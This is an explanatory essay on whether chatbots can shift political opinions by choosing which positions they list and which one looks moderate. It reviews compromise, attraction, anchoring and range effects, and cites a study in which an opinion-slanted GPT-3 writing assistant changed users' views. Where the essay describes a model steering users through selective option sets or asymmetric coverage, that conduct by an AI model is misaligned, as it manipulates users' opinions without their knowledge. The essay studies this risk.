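# Can language models shift opinions by framing what counts as moderate?

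## What does it mean to frame a position as moderate?

A political position is moderate only in relation to other positions. A moderate view on taxes or immigration lies between views that go further in either direction, so people need some idea of those other views to identify it. The same view can stop being moderate when it is compared with a different set of views.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, supply comparisons of this kind whenever they answer a contested question with a list. A typical answer sets out a few positions, gives some reasons for each and describes one as the middle course. The list of positions a person sees on a question is an *option set*. A model's choice of option set might change what people consider moderate, which might then change their own opinions. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from distinguishing these two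 effects.

### One wage, two lists

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what the hourly minimum wage in the United States should be. One answer might list $8, $12 and $15 as the main proposals, while another might list $12, $15 and $25. Both answers could describe every figure accurately and recommend none of them. But $15 is the highest figure in the first list and the middle one in the second, so a user could see it as the ambitious demand after reading the first answer and as the compromise after reading the second.

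The lists are hypothetical, but their figures are close to real ones. *Map compares US states' minimum wage as changes proposed* (Hooson, 2026) reported that the federal minimum had been $7.25 since 2009, that a Texas legislator had just filed a state bill for $15, and that a bill in the US House proposed $25 by 2031 for large employers and by 2038 for smaller ones. Washington state's minimum was already $17.13. A $15 minimum would therefore more than double the current one in Texas but fall below the current one in Washington. A chatbot could defend either list, because the low one starts near the current federal minimum and the high one covers a bill that is before Congress. The high list also has a gap, since it starts at $12 and leaves out anything close to the current federal minimum.

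Karceski (2024) works through nearly the same case in *Searching for the Center*, a sociology dissertation on what Americans mean by the political center. He imagines a survey that offers minimum wages of $0, $7.25, $10, $15 and $20, where the middle choice is $10. If the options were $0, $5, $7.25, $10 and $12, the middle choice would be $7.25, and keeping the current law would become the centrist position. Karceski concludes that whoever can influence which options are under discussion can move this kind of center, and he considers that influence a form of power. He says he has never seen a survey ask the question this way, because most policy questions only let people support or oppose a single proposal. Chatbots readily produce lists of graded options, so they may present people with this kind of choice more often than pollsters do.

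Wages are an easy case because dollar amounts have an order. Karceski contrasts them with carbon tax revenue, which a government could pay out to households, use to cut sales taxes, or invest in green energy or carbon capture. Those options have no obvious order, and so no middle, until someone chooses a scale to rank them on. A chatbot that called one of them the moderate choice would be choosing the scale as well as the options.

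The word "moderate" can also mean something other than the middle of a list. It can refer to the median of public opinion, with half the public on either side, or describe a politician who votes with the other party more often than colleagues do. A position can be moderate in one sense but not another. In one of Karceski's hypothetical cases, 55% of the public favors the most liberal of three fiscal policies, 25% the one in between and 20% the most conservative. The midpoint is the policy in between, but the median citizen favors the liberal one. His real example is Senator Kyrsten Sinema, whom journalists called a centrist. In 2021 she opposed a minimum wage increase in a COVID relief bill, when polls showed that a large majority of Americans favored a $15 minimum. A reader may take "moderate" to mean "popular" or "sensible" when the writer meant only "between the other two".

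### What a model controls

In an answer like the ones above, a model controls which positions appear, how they are labeled, what order they come in, and how much space and argument each gets. The low list and the high list differ only in which positions appear. Labels can work against the list: a chatbot could give the high list and still call $15 a fringe demand. An answer might also spend two paragraphs on the case for $15 and half a sentence on $25, so that $25 does little more than show how far the debate extends. Real answers vary in all four respects at once, and an experiment that changes several of them together cannot show which one had the effect.

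None of this requires the model to take a side. Neither wage list contains factual errors or advocacy. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which describes OpenAI's own testing, similarly separates "personal political expression", where a model presents political opinions as its own, from "asymmetric coverage", where it emphasizes one perspective or omits others although several are legitimate and the user did not ask for one side. OpenAI notes that asymmetric coverage can appear "even when individual facts are correct."

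It is harder to settle whether a selective list is dishonest. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) forbids models from steering users in pursuit of their own agenda, including through selective emphasis or the omission of viewpoints. It also treats deliberately withholding information as lying by omission if that information would materially change the user's understanding. But an answer with three wage figures leaves out every other figure, and a model might produce the low list because those numbers were common in its training text. A rule about deliberate omission does not obviously cover that. OpenAI also tells models to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Applying that rule requires a *reference standard*, something to compare the option set with, such as public opinion,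 party positions or expert views, and different standards could favor different lists.

Some answers avoid the problem by presenting no middle position. In the same document, one of OpenAI's model answers on whether taxes on the wealthy should rise gives the case for, then the case against, and mentions no rates. It doesn't indicate which increases count as large, so it cannot make a particular rate look moderate. It is also less useful to someone who wants to know how much taxes should rise.

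### From perception to opinion to choice

The high list could change how someone sees $15 without changing what they support. *Perceived position* is where a person places a policy on a scale from one extreme to the other, whether or not they support it. A small-business owner might read the high list, decide that $15 is a middle-of-the-road proposal, and still think that $10 is right. Researchers therefore have to measure a person's *own opinion* separately. Even someone whose opinion changes may never act on it, because few people choose a candidate on the minimum wage alone.

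The full claim about influence is that the option set shifts where a position seems to fall, which changes people's own opinions, which then changes a choice or a vote. The effect can shrink at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the high list makes $15 look 8 points less extreme on a 100-point scale, and that each point adds 0.2 percentage points of support. Support then rises by 1.6 percentage points. If one in ten of the new supporters changes a vote as a result, the effect on the vote is 0.16 percentage points. An experiment that measured only perception would find the 8-point shift but would not measure the effects on support or votes.

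Opinion can also change without any change in perceived position. Some people may favor $15 just because it lies between two other options, a tendency psychologists call the *compromise effect*, without thinking it any less left-wing than before. Others may learn from the high list that someone in Congress has proposed $25, a true and relevant fact, and reasonably reconsider their view. A rise in support for $15 would look the same in all these cases, although most people would object to some of them much more than others. To tell them apart, researchers need to measure separately what people perceive, what they know and what they favor.

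### The Overton window

Popular discussion of these questions usually relies on the *Overton window*, the range of positions that a public treats as acceptable at a given time. Joseph Overton worked at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. According to the center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), he developed the idea in the mid-1990s to explain to potential donors how an organization could affect policy without running in elections or voting on laws. He arranged the policies on any issue from the least government interference to the most, rather than from left to right. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site, described a version he made by writing the numbers 0 to 100 down the side of a legal pad and covering it with a piece of clear plastic that showed only 30 to 60. Politicians would consider the options that showed through the plastic, so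 anyone who wanted a 20% tax rate would first have to slide the plastic to include it.

In this original sense, the window covers what politicians can safely support politically. The Mackinac Center describes them as followers more than leaders, who stay within limits that families, workplaces, churches, media and other institutions set over long periods. Its example of a shift is Prohibition, when federal law banned the sale of alcohol. Virtually no politician would propose such a ban today.

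Some people now interpret the Overton window as a tactic in which advocates demand something extreme so that a milder proposal looks reasonable. Conceptually's *The Overton window*, a popular explainer, attributes to Overton the view that pushing extreme positions changes public opinion more effectively. The Mackinac Center's own explanations instead emphasize research, persuasion and slow changes in social norms. The tactical interpretation is a hypothesis about *range effects*, in which an option looks less extreme once a more extreme option on the same side is added. The existence of a window doesn't show that this hypothesis is true.

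The window also differs from anything in a single chatbot answer. It belongs to a whole public, changes over years, and concerns which positions are acceptable, whereas perceived position concerns where a policy falls on the scale. Someone can place a policy at the far end of the scale and still think it legitimate to propose. A user might take the high list as a clue to the window and conclude that $25 must be a respectable position if the chatbot mentions it. That would change the user's beliefs about what other people accept, which are also separate from the user's own opinion. In research on language models, *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) gives the term another meaning, the range of political positions a model will express, and maps that range for 28 models. Those ranges don't show what any public accepts.

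### How to read an experiment

Most of the evidence on option sets comes from randomized survey experiments. Researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a text, then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, party, prior opinions and all other traits, measured or not. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the differences in the text caused it.

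In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. A second had a writing assistant, built on OpenAI's early model GPT-3, that suggested text arguing that social media is good, and a third had the same assistant arguing that it is bad. Everyone then took an opinion survey. The researchers delayed the central question so that people would be less inclined to give the answer they thought was expected. The side the assistant argued affected both what people wrote and how they answered the survey.

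The meaning of such a result depends on the comparison group. Comparing one assistant group with the unaided writers mixes the effect of the slant with the effect of having an assistant at all. Comparing the two assistant groups isolates the slant, but it combines the effects of two opposite slants and cannot show which group moved. A test of the wage lists should also have three groups, shown a low list, a high list or no list. It would test something different, though, because Jakesch and colleagues deliberately set their assistant to argue strongly for one side.

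Researchers report the size of an effect in points or in standard deviations. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal), people who saw the low list place $15 at 70 on average, and people who saw the high list place it at 62. The effect is 8 points. Percentage points, by contrast, measure changes in the share of people. If support for $15 rises from 40% to 46% of a group, it has risen by 6 percentage points.

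Studies use different scales, and 8 points out of 100 is hard to compare with half a point out of 5. A *standard deviation* (SD) measures how spread out the answers are, and dividing by it puts the results on a common footing:

effect in SD = (average in one group − average in the other) ÷ standard deviation of the answers

If the standard deviation is 20, the 8-point shift is 0.4 SD. With answers that follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 66th percentile, while a shift of 0.1 SD would move them only to the 54th. A drawback of this conversion is that the same 8 points look larger in a group whose members mostly agree, because its standard deviation is smaller.

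The margin of error on the 8-point effect depends on sample size. With a standard deviation of 20 and 500 people in each group, it is about 2.5 points either way. With 50 people in each group, it is nearly 8, so the true effect could be close to zero. The average also doesn't show how the change was distributed. An average opinion change of 4 points could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in ten moved 40 points and the rest didn't move.

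## Why do people favor the middle of the options they are shown?

The low and high wage lists both include $12 and $15, but the middle figure is $12 on the low list and $15 on the high one. Since the late 1980s, marketing researchers have found that many people move toward whichever option is in the middle, even though someone who prefers $12 to $15 should prefer it whichever list they see. Most of the evidence for this compromise effect comes from experiments on shopping choices, where researchers can vary price and quality and keep everything else the same. Later tests with policy choices build on those experiments.

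### The camera experiment

In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) gave university students pictures and descriptions of Minolta cameras from a store catalog and asked which they would choose. One group of 106 saw two cameras, and another of 115 saw the same two plus a more expensive model.

| Camera | Price | Share in the set of two | Share in the set of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-370 | $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
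| Maxxum 3000i | $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
| Maxxum 7000i | $469.99 | not offered | 21% |

Students chose the two cheaper cameras equally often when they saw only those two. When the options also included the $469.99 model, more than twice as many students chose the $239.99 camera as the cheapest one.

To measure the effect, call the cheapest camera A, the middle one B and the most expensive one C. The measure is B's share of all choices of A or B when C is also on offer, minus its share when only A and B are:

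compromise effect = [B ÷ (A + B) with C on offer] − [B ÷ (A + B) without C]

For the cameras, this gives 57 ÷ (57 + 22) − 50 ÷ (50 + 50) = 0.72 − 0.50 = 0.22, or 22 percentage points. The margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the effect is clearly above zero but its size is uncertain. The formula leaves out the people who chose C because adding C draws buyers away from A, B or both, and B's raw share would mix any such loss with a change in how people compare A and B.

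Three years earlier, *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) had predicted the effect and tested it on 372 students. Some of the tests had the same structure as the two wage lists. Students chose among three $12 calculators from a range that went from simple and reliable to elaborate and fault-prone, and the set of three shifted up or down that range. A calculator with 16 functions and a 3% chance of needing repair took 48% of choices when it was in the middle, but only 26% when it was the simplest of the three. A 24-function calculator, however, did no better in the middle, where it took 45%, than as the most elaborate option, where it took 47%. Across five types of product, being in the middle raised an option's share by an average of 17.5 percentage points, and the gain was statistically significant in 9 of 11 cases.

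The added option can have this effect even if nobody can choose it. Simonson asked students to choose between a battery that lasted 12 hours, with a 2% risk of corrosion, and one that lasted 14 hours, with a 4% risk. Given only these two, 57% chose the 12-hour battery. Its share rose to 66% when the questionnaire also described a 10-hour battery that was out of stock, and fell to 40% when the unavailable battery lasted 16 hours. A chatbot's list may have a similar effect when it includes proposals that have no chance of becoming law.

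### Two rules of rational choice

The standard theory of choice assumes that people attach a value to each option and pick the one with the highest value. Tversky and Simonson (1993) call this value maximization and review the evidence against it in *Context-Dependent Preferences*.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) is the rule that a choice between A and B should not depend on whether C is available. A diner who prefers chicken to fish should not switch to fish after learning that the kitchen also has steak. Researchers who study groups usually apply the rule to the ratio between A's share of choices and B's, so if A and B are equally popular, they should stay equally popular after C is added. *Regularity* is the weaker rule that adding an option should not increase the share of people who choose an existing one.

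The camera results break IIA at the group level. With 21% of students choosing the most expensive camera, the rule predicts that the other two would get 39.5% each, but the middle camera got 57% and the cheapest got 22%. This alone doesn't prove that any student was inconsistent. As Simonson and Tversky point out, when people's tastes differ, a new option can change the ratio between two old ones even if every individual has a fixed ranking. But the most natural change would be a drop in the middle camera's share relative to the cheapest, because an expensive camera should appeal mainly to people who would otherwise buy the next most expensive one. If all of its 21% had come from the middle camera, the shares would have been 50% for the cheapest, 29% for the middle and 21% for the most expensive, and the compromise effect would have been −13 points.

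If each student's ranking of the cameras were fixed, the positive effect could be at most 13 points. Even that would require everyone who chose the $469.99 camera to prefer the $169.99 one to the camera in between. Few shoppers have such tastes, so the third camera almost certainly changed how some students compared the two cheaper ones.

The evidence that people violate regularity is weaker. The middle camera's share rose from 50% to 57%, which violates the rule, but chance could easily produce a 7-point difference in groups of this size. Other compromise effects are consistent with regularity. In one of Simonson and Tversky's tests with cassette players, 55% of people chose a $64.99 Sony over a $39.99 Emerson. When a $149.99 Sony was added, the $64.99 Sony's share fell to 48%, but the Emerson's fell much further, from 45% to 9%. Among people who chose one of those two models, the share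 choosing the $64.99 Sony therefore rose from 55% to 84%, a compromise effect of 29 points.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander (2017), in *Comparison-Based Choices*, study an extreme version of this behavior, in which a person always takes the option at a given position, such as the middle of three. This person would choose $12 from the low wage list and $15 from the high one, and has no preference between the two amounts until someone supplies a list. If many people chose this way, whoever wrote the list would in effect determine their opinions.

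### Adding a clearly worse option

The *attraction effect* also involves a third option, but one that hardly anyone wants. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto first reported it in 1982. They added an option that was worse than the first of two existing options in every important respect, but not worse than the second in all of them. The first option then became more popular.

In Simonson's beer experiment, 31% of students chose a $1.90 six-pack with a quality rating of 65 over a $2.80 six-pack rated 75. The cheaper beer's share rose to 43% when the set also included a $2.20 beer rated 65, which offered the same quality as the $1.90 beer for more money. Its share fell to 19% when the extra beer was rated 75 and cost $3.10, because that made the $2.80 beer look like the bargain. In the camera experiment, by contrast, the expensive model was a serious choice with better features, and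 a fifth of the students chose it.

The attraction effect is the clearer violation of regularity. Simonson and Tversky offered people a choice between $6 in cash and an elegant Cross pen, and 36% chose the pen. When they added an unattractive pen, only 2% chose it, but the Cross pen's share rose to 46%, though this difference was only marginally significant. In a similar test with microwave ovens, adding a less attractive Panasonic raised the better Panasonic's share from 43% to 60%.

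Researchers have disputed since 2014 whether any of this happens in ordinary shopping. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies with fruit, drinks, hotel rooms, films and other things that people could taste, see or recognize, and found no attraction effect in any of them. Adding a worse option sometimes made people less likely to choose the one it resembled. When they added diluted grape Kool-Aid to a choice between cherry and grape, the share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%, though this could be due to chance. They also failed to replicate the five earlier studies that had found the effect with realistic products, including two by Simonson and Tversky.

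Their explanation is that the effect depends on numbers. They asked people to choose between a safe gamble and a riskier one with a larger prize, with or without a third gamble that was worse than the riskier one. When people read the chances of winning as percentages, adding the third gamble raised the share choosing the riskier one from 14% to 28%. When people saw the same chances as shaded areas on a wheel, the share rose only from 24% to 26%. The attraction effect is therefore a doubtful explanation of how chatbots might influence opinion, since chatbots describe most political positions in words. A chatbot would also have little reason to list a proposal that is plainly inferior to another, whereas more extreme proposals are common in political debate.

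### Rival explanations

Simonson and Tversky explain the compromise effect with *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. They suggest that people compare the options with one another and treat each disadvantage as a loss. An extreme option has a large disadvantage compared with the opposite extreme, while a middle option has only small ones.

Small invented numbers show how this favors the middle. Score three cameras from 1 to 3 on quality and on affordability:

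- A, the cheap one, scores 1 on quality and 3 on affordability.
- B, in the middle, scores 2 on both.
- C, the expensive one, scores 3 on quality and 1 on affordability.

Suppose each point of advantage over another camera adds 1 to a camera's total, and each point of disadvantage subtracts 2. When only A and B are offered, each is one point ahead on one feature and one point behind on the other, so they tie at 1 − 2 = −1. When C is added, A is also compared with a camera that is two points better on quality and two points worse on affordability. This adds 2 − 4 = −2 to A's total, bringing it to −3. C's total is −3 for the same reason. B is only one point away from C on each feature, so its total is −1 − 1 = −2, the highest of the three. If disadvantages counted the same as advantages, all three cameras would tie at zero.

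The same arithmetic would apply to the minimum wage if people weighed higher pay for workers against lower costs for employers. A high minimum does very well on pay and very badly on costs.

Loss aversion also explains why the middle option doesn't always gain most. Simonson and Tversky found that people often avoided the lowest quality in a set but didn't much mind the highest price. When students chose between the $39.99 Emerson and the $149.99 Sony, they split almost evenly, 51% to 49%. When the $64.99 Sony was added between them, the Emerson got 9% and the expensive Sony 43%. Simonson and Tversky call this pattern polarization. They guess that quality is the purpose of a purchase and price only a means to it, so the worst quality in a set seems less acceptable than the worst price. If voters similarly care about one side of a policy more than the other, adding a middle position could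 favor one extreme over the other.

Simonson's original explanation was that people look for reasons to justify their choices. A shopper who can't decide whether quality or price matters more can defend the middle option as a combination of both. This predicts a stronger effect when people expect others to judge their choice, but the evidence is mixed. Simonson told some students that their classmates would evaluate their decisions and promised others confidentiality. In a pilot study with 147 students, the compromise effect was significantly stronger among those who expected an evaluation. In the main study, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points and could have been due to chance, although the attraction effect was stronger.

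He then asked another 100 students how a class would react to each choice. The students expected a middle option to draw less criticism, but didn't think it would be significantly easier to justify. Some described people who habitually choose the middle as "wishy washy" or as settling for mediocrity. People may therefore favor the middle more to avoid criticism than because it is easy to argue for.

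To test whether people choose the middle to avoid thinking, Simonson had 21 graduate students think aloud while they chose. Those who chose the middle seem to have weighed the options, failed to reach a clear preference, and used the middle position to break the tie. Of the transcripts that ended in a middle choice, 71% were longer than the median, compared with 32% of the others. Students who chose the middle were also more likely to say the decision was hard. Many gave the middle position as their reason, so the effect doesn't depend on people being unaware of it.

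### When the menu carries information

The remaining explanation is that choosing the middle is a sensible inference. *Extending Compromise Models*, a marketing paper, attributes it to Drazen Prelec, Birger Wernerfelt and Florian Zettelmeyer, who proposed it in 1997. Shoppers may not know how much quality they need, but they often know how they compare with other people. If they assume that a store stocks what its customers want, they can infer other people's tastes from the range on the shelf. Someone with average needs can then choose the middle, and someone with modest needs can choose something cheaper.

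A user who knows little about wages but considers herself politically average would therefore choose $12 from the low list and $15 from the high one. She would be following the same rule both times. The rule would work well if each list reflected what people actually think, so any mistake she made would be in assuming that it did.

The inference account predicts that the effect will weaken when people already know what is available. Simonson and Tversky tested this by showing students five cameras, including the original three, before asking them to choose from two or three. The effect persisted, so they concluded that differences in what students knew about the market could not explain it. But seeing five cameras in a catalog doesn't tell students which ones most people buy, and they could still have taken the smaller set as a hint about what is popular.

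A different experiment from the same paper is harder to explain by inference. Students first chose among gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or CDs. Each extra coupon cost some students $5 in cash and others $15. Everyone then chose between gifts in which a coupon cost $10. Of those who had seen the $5 price, 73% chose the gift with more cash, compared with 47% of those who had seen the $15 price. The earlier gifts gave no information about how much a coupon was worth to the person choosing. The result concerns contrast between trade-offs, not middle positions, but it shows that options can influence a later choice after they are no longer offered. The same could happen in a long conversation with a chatbot.

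The best evidence for inference comes from Ekström (2020), a study run with a large US hospital that mailed a donation appeal to 63,494 people. The hospital's usual letter suggested $10, $50 or $100 and left a blank for any other amount. A longer version suggested $10, $50, $100, $250 or $500, which put $100 in the middle. The longer version tripled the likelihood of a $100 donation and raised the average gift.

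Ekström's other letter suggested only $10 and $500, again with a blank. This letter produced the same average gift and the same share of $100 donations as the longer list, according to the working paper, *The (un)compromise effect* (2018). But 90% of donors wrote in their own amount, compared with 30% of those who got the longer list. People apparently used the two end points to work out what a reasonable gift was, even though $100 wasn't listed. The $500 figure may also have pulled donations upward as an anchor. The two mechanisms overlap, since Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* that reluctance to make extreme adjustments is one cause of anchoring.

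If political questions work the same way, a chatbot could influence what people consider reasonable without naming a middle position. It could mention the lowest and highest proposals and leave users to find the middle themselves. They might then feel they had reached it independently.

The explanations differ most when the list comes from a source that people consider knowledgeable. The source matters a great deal under the inference account but not under loss aversion, because an option's disadvantages are the same whoever wrote the list. Three wage figures drawn from a hat reveal nothing about the debate, but a user could see the same figures as a summary of serious opinion if they came from a system that has processed millions of documents, and would then have good reason to give them weight. However, a model may have produced them for variety, or because they were common in its training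 text, and neither makes them a fair sample of what people believe.

An experiment could separate the accounts by showing everyone the same list and varying only what they are told about its source. If the effect shrank when people learned that the figures were arbitrary, inference would explain much of the effect, and telling users how a chatbot selected its options might protect them. Such a notice would do little if the effect stayed the same.

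### How robust is the effect?

The compromise effect has held up better than the attraction effect. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha, 2016) combined 142 experimental observations and found that people chose middle options significantly more often than others. The size of the effect varied with the design of the experiment, by up to three times its average. The effect tended to be weaker when people traded price against quality, and when researchers added a third option to a pair, as in the camera experiment. It tended to be stronger when the options differed in more than two ways, or in features without numbers. The result for features without numbers is the reverse of what Frederick and colleagues found for the attraction effect, which makes the compromise effect the more plausible of the two for political positions described in words.

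Part of the variation comes from how researchers measure the effect. Some measure the change in the middle option's raw share, some the change in its share relative to one competitor, and some how often people choose it. For the cameras, the raw share rose by 7 points and the relative share by 22, and 57% of people chose the middle option, compared with the 33% expected by chance. For the cassette players, the raw share fell by 7 points while the relative share rose by 29. Neumann and colleagues warn that the three measures can lead to opposite conclusions about what strengthens the effect.

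In an earlier analysis of 83 comparisons from 13 studies, *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (2011), the same three researchers found that adding an option broke IIA on average and sometimes broke regularity too. Students responded no differently from other people, which answers a common objection to laboratory research. The distance between the extremes and the middle made no clear difference, so the analysis doesn't support the idea, at least for shopping, that a more outrageous extreme draws more people to the middle. The researchers also note that Simonson himself had since argued that, because such reversals are easy to demonstrate, researchers may overstate how far people construct their preferences on the spot.

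The effect also appears when people choose among gambles. Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues gave 550 people ordered lists of choices about lotteries (*Measuring and controlling for the compromise effect when estimating risk preference parameters*, 2019). Economists use the point on such a list where a person is indifferent between the alternatives to estimate how much risk that person will accept. When the researchers changed which choices fell in the middle, their estimates of people's attitudes to risk changed too. When they adjusted their statistical model to include a penalty for answers far from the middle of the list, the estimates stayed the same whichever choices were in the middle.

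The people in this experiment behaved as if they had a stable attitude to risk, plus a pull toward the center of whatever list they saw, which is more reassuring than if they had always taken the middle option. If political opinions are similar, a list of positions could distort what people say they favor without replacing what they think, and researchers could estimate the size of the distortion. Simonson and Tversky also expected little effect on people with well-established preferences, such as shoppers who always buy the same brand. The effect may be similarly small for committed party supporters on familiar issues.

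How researchers ask for an opinion also matters. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* (Lee, Mazar and Morewedge, 2026) studies why people are swayed less by the surrounding options when they say what they would pay for something than when they choose between things. By analogy, asking people to pick a minimum wage from a list may show a larger effect than asking how strongly they support a $15 minimum. A chatbot user who later answers an ordinary survey question, or votes yes or no on a single proposal, is closer to the second case.

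Longer lists can weaken the aversion to extremes. *Seemingly More Extreme* reports nine studies, with 9,671 people, in which consumers chose objectively more extreme options from larger sets. A large set tends to contain several options near each end, so a fairly extreme one no longer stands out. A chatbot that listed seven wage figures instead of three might therefore make people more willing to choose a high or low one, even though the longer list would seem more balanced.

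Moral considerations can overturn the preference for the middle option. *How altruistic alternatives reverse the compromise effect* describes five experiments with products that had features such as fair-trade certification or a donation to charity. People had difficulty accepting trade-offs that involved those features, and the usual preference for the middle changed substantially. Many political questions involve similar trade-offs. Someone who sees a minimum wage as a matter of what workers are owed may regard a figure halfway between two proposals as partly unjust rather than as a sensible balance.

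## How do anchors and extreme options change what looks extreme?

Extreme options put other options in the middle, but they can also influence people who aren't choosing between them. A user who reads that some politicians want a $25 minimum wage may give a higher figure when asked what the minimum should be. This is the *anchoring effect*. The same user may also find $15 less radical than before, which is a range effect. The two are easy to confuse because both seem to help the campaign for higher wages, but an anchor pulls a person's own estimate toward the extreme value, while a range effect pushes their judgment of other options away from it.

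### The wheel of fortune

In their classic demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman (1974, *Judgment under Uncertainty*) asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. They first spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100, and asked whether the true percentage was higher or lower. The median estimate was 25% among people who got 10 and 45% among people who got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

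A 55-point difference between the anchors therefore moved the estimates by 20 points, or about 0.36 points for each point of difference. If preferred minimum wages responded the same way, replacing an $8 anchor with a $25 one would raise the median answer by about $6. The real effect is probably much smaller, since most people know more about wages than about UN membership and would be stating a preference rather than guessing a fact.

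People also anchor on numbers they work out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from the result. The order of a chatbot's list might matter for a similar reason, because a reader who sees $25 first starts from a higher number than one who sees $8 first.

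### Why do anchors work?

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that anchors work because people start from them and adjust too little. In later versions of this account, people move away from an implausible anchor, checking as they go, and stop at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who considers any minimum wage between $11 and $17 reasonable would stop near $17 if she started from $25, and near $11 if she started from $8. Someone with firmer views, who considers only $13 to $14 reasonable, would end up in almost the same place from either anchor.

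If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people. In the largest, 368 people estimated quantities such as the height of the tallest redwood after seeing a high or low example answer. The example strongly affected their estimates, but a time limit that cut the average response from about 10 seconds to 4 didn't make this effect significantly stronger. Neither did time pressure in the other three studies. The researchers conclude that the current model is wrong, although they still consider some form of adjustment the most promising explanation.

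Another explanation of anchoring is that the anchor affects what comes to mind. In *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect* (1997), Strack and Mussweiler proposed that comparing something with an anchor makes certain information more accessible, and that people then use it in their own estimate. A person who considers whether the minimum wage should be as high as $25 might think about rents in expensive cities, and still have those rents in mind when she names a figure. This would be the most important mechanism for political opinion, because the anchor would change which arguments people consider. However, the evidence for it is weak. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory* (2019), Harris and colleagues ran five experiments and found no sign of it. Röseler and colleagues regard the account as falsified. Harris and colleagues were more cautious, and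 also concluded that some earlier tests had a weak theoretical basis.

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argue that an anchor changes how people use the scale. After people think about a height of 800 meters, lower heights seem small, so they give the Eiffel Tower a higher number even though they don't picture it as any taller. Similarly, a user who wants a "fairly high" minimum wage might say $15 before reading about the $25 proposal and $18 afterward, without wanting a more generous policy.

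In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) tested whether anchors work by distorting the scale people use to answer. In Prague, 512 participants compared the sizes of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower and a football field, with random numbers of meters from a simulated slot machine. They then estimated each object's size in the same order, so 12 other questions in meters came between each anchor and its estimate. Those questions should have overwritten any distortion of the scale. But estimates were still about 234 meters higher with the highest anchors than with the lowest, and the number considered just before each estimate had little effect. A distorted scale therefore can't be the main cause of anchoring in experiments like this one, although it may contribute elsewhere.

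People may also take the anchor as a hint, as they may with the options on a menu. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found that less informative anchors had weaker effects. It also found stronger anchoring when people had to think about something else at the same time, which fits the adjustment account better than the time-pressure results do. A figure from a bill before Congress is more informative than a number from a wheel, so it might shift a chatbot user's estimate more.

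### How strong is anchoring on opinions?

Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results and found that anchoring has a large effect on average, about 0.83 SD, enough to move a person from the middle of a group to about the 80th percentile. The effect remained large after they allowed for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results. But it varied greatly between studies, and was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number, when people saw it without comparing it with anything, or when it measured something other than the quantity they were estimating. A chatbot's mention of $25 is not random, but a user may read past it without considering whether the minimum should be higher or lower.

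Many classic anchoring experiments ask about facts, such as the length of a river, where an anchor can lead people to a wrong answer. The right minimum wage is partly a question of values, so studies of how much people will pay for things are more relevant. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviewed 53 such studies and noted that the early ones found strong anchoring, while later ones found weaker and less consistent effects. One of the later studies, by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Maniadis, repeated a well-known experiment and found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries (quoted in Collins, *Replicating anchoring effects*).

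Anchoring also depends on how people give their answers. Röseler and colleagues found strong anchoring when people typed in a number, but mixed results when they marked a visual scale. There was no anchoring when 60 people chose between two answers, although that study was small and used a different task, judging the letters in a grid. An anchor might therefore affect answers to a survey that asks what the minimum wage should be, but have little effect on a yes-or-no vote on $15.

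Anchors can have lasting effects. Bahník cites one study in which an anchor still influenced estimates a week later, and another in which anchors influenced how people valued goods after eight weeks. It is harder to say who is most vulnerable. In the metastudy, people who felt they knew more about a subject showed less anchoring. But in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analyzed more than 50,000 estimates and found that most tests of susceptibility give unreliable scores for individuals. Someone swayed by an anchor on one question may not be swayed on the next, so a developer could not easily identify the users who need protection.

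Users might also influence the model. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) gave six small language models questions like the one about the United Nations and found that higher anchors mostly shifted their answers upward. The models, which included GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, are far less capable than current chatbots. If current chatbots behave similarly, a user who asked whether the minimum wage should be above $25 could get a list with higher figures than a user who asked about $8. The first user might then take that list as independent evidence of what is reasonable.

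### Range and rank

For range effects there is a theory with an exact formula. In the mid-1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed *range-frequency theory*, in which people judge an item in two ways at once. They consider how far it lies between the lowest and highest items they have in mind, and how many of the other items it exceeds. The judgment is a weighted average of the two:

judgment = w × place in the range + (1 − w) × place in the ranking

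place in the range = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

place in the ranking = (rank − 1) ÷ (number of items − 1)

Ranks start at the lowest item, so both places run from 0 to 1. The weight w is usually about 0.5 but can be higher when the presentation draws attention to the two ends.

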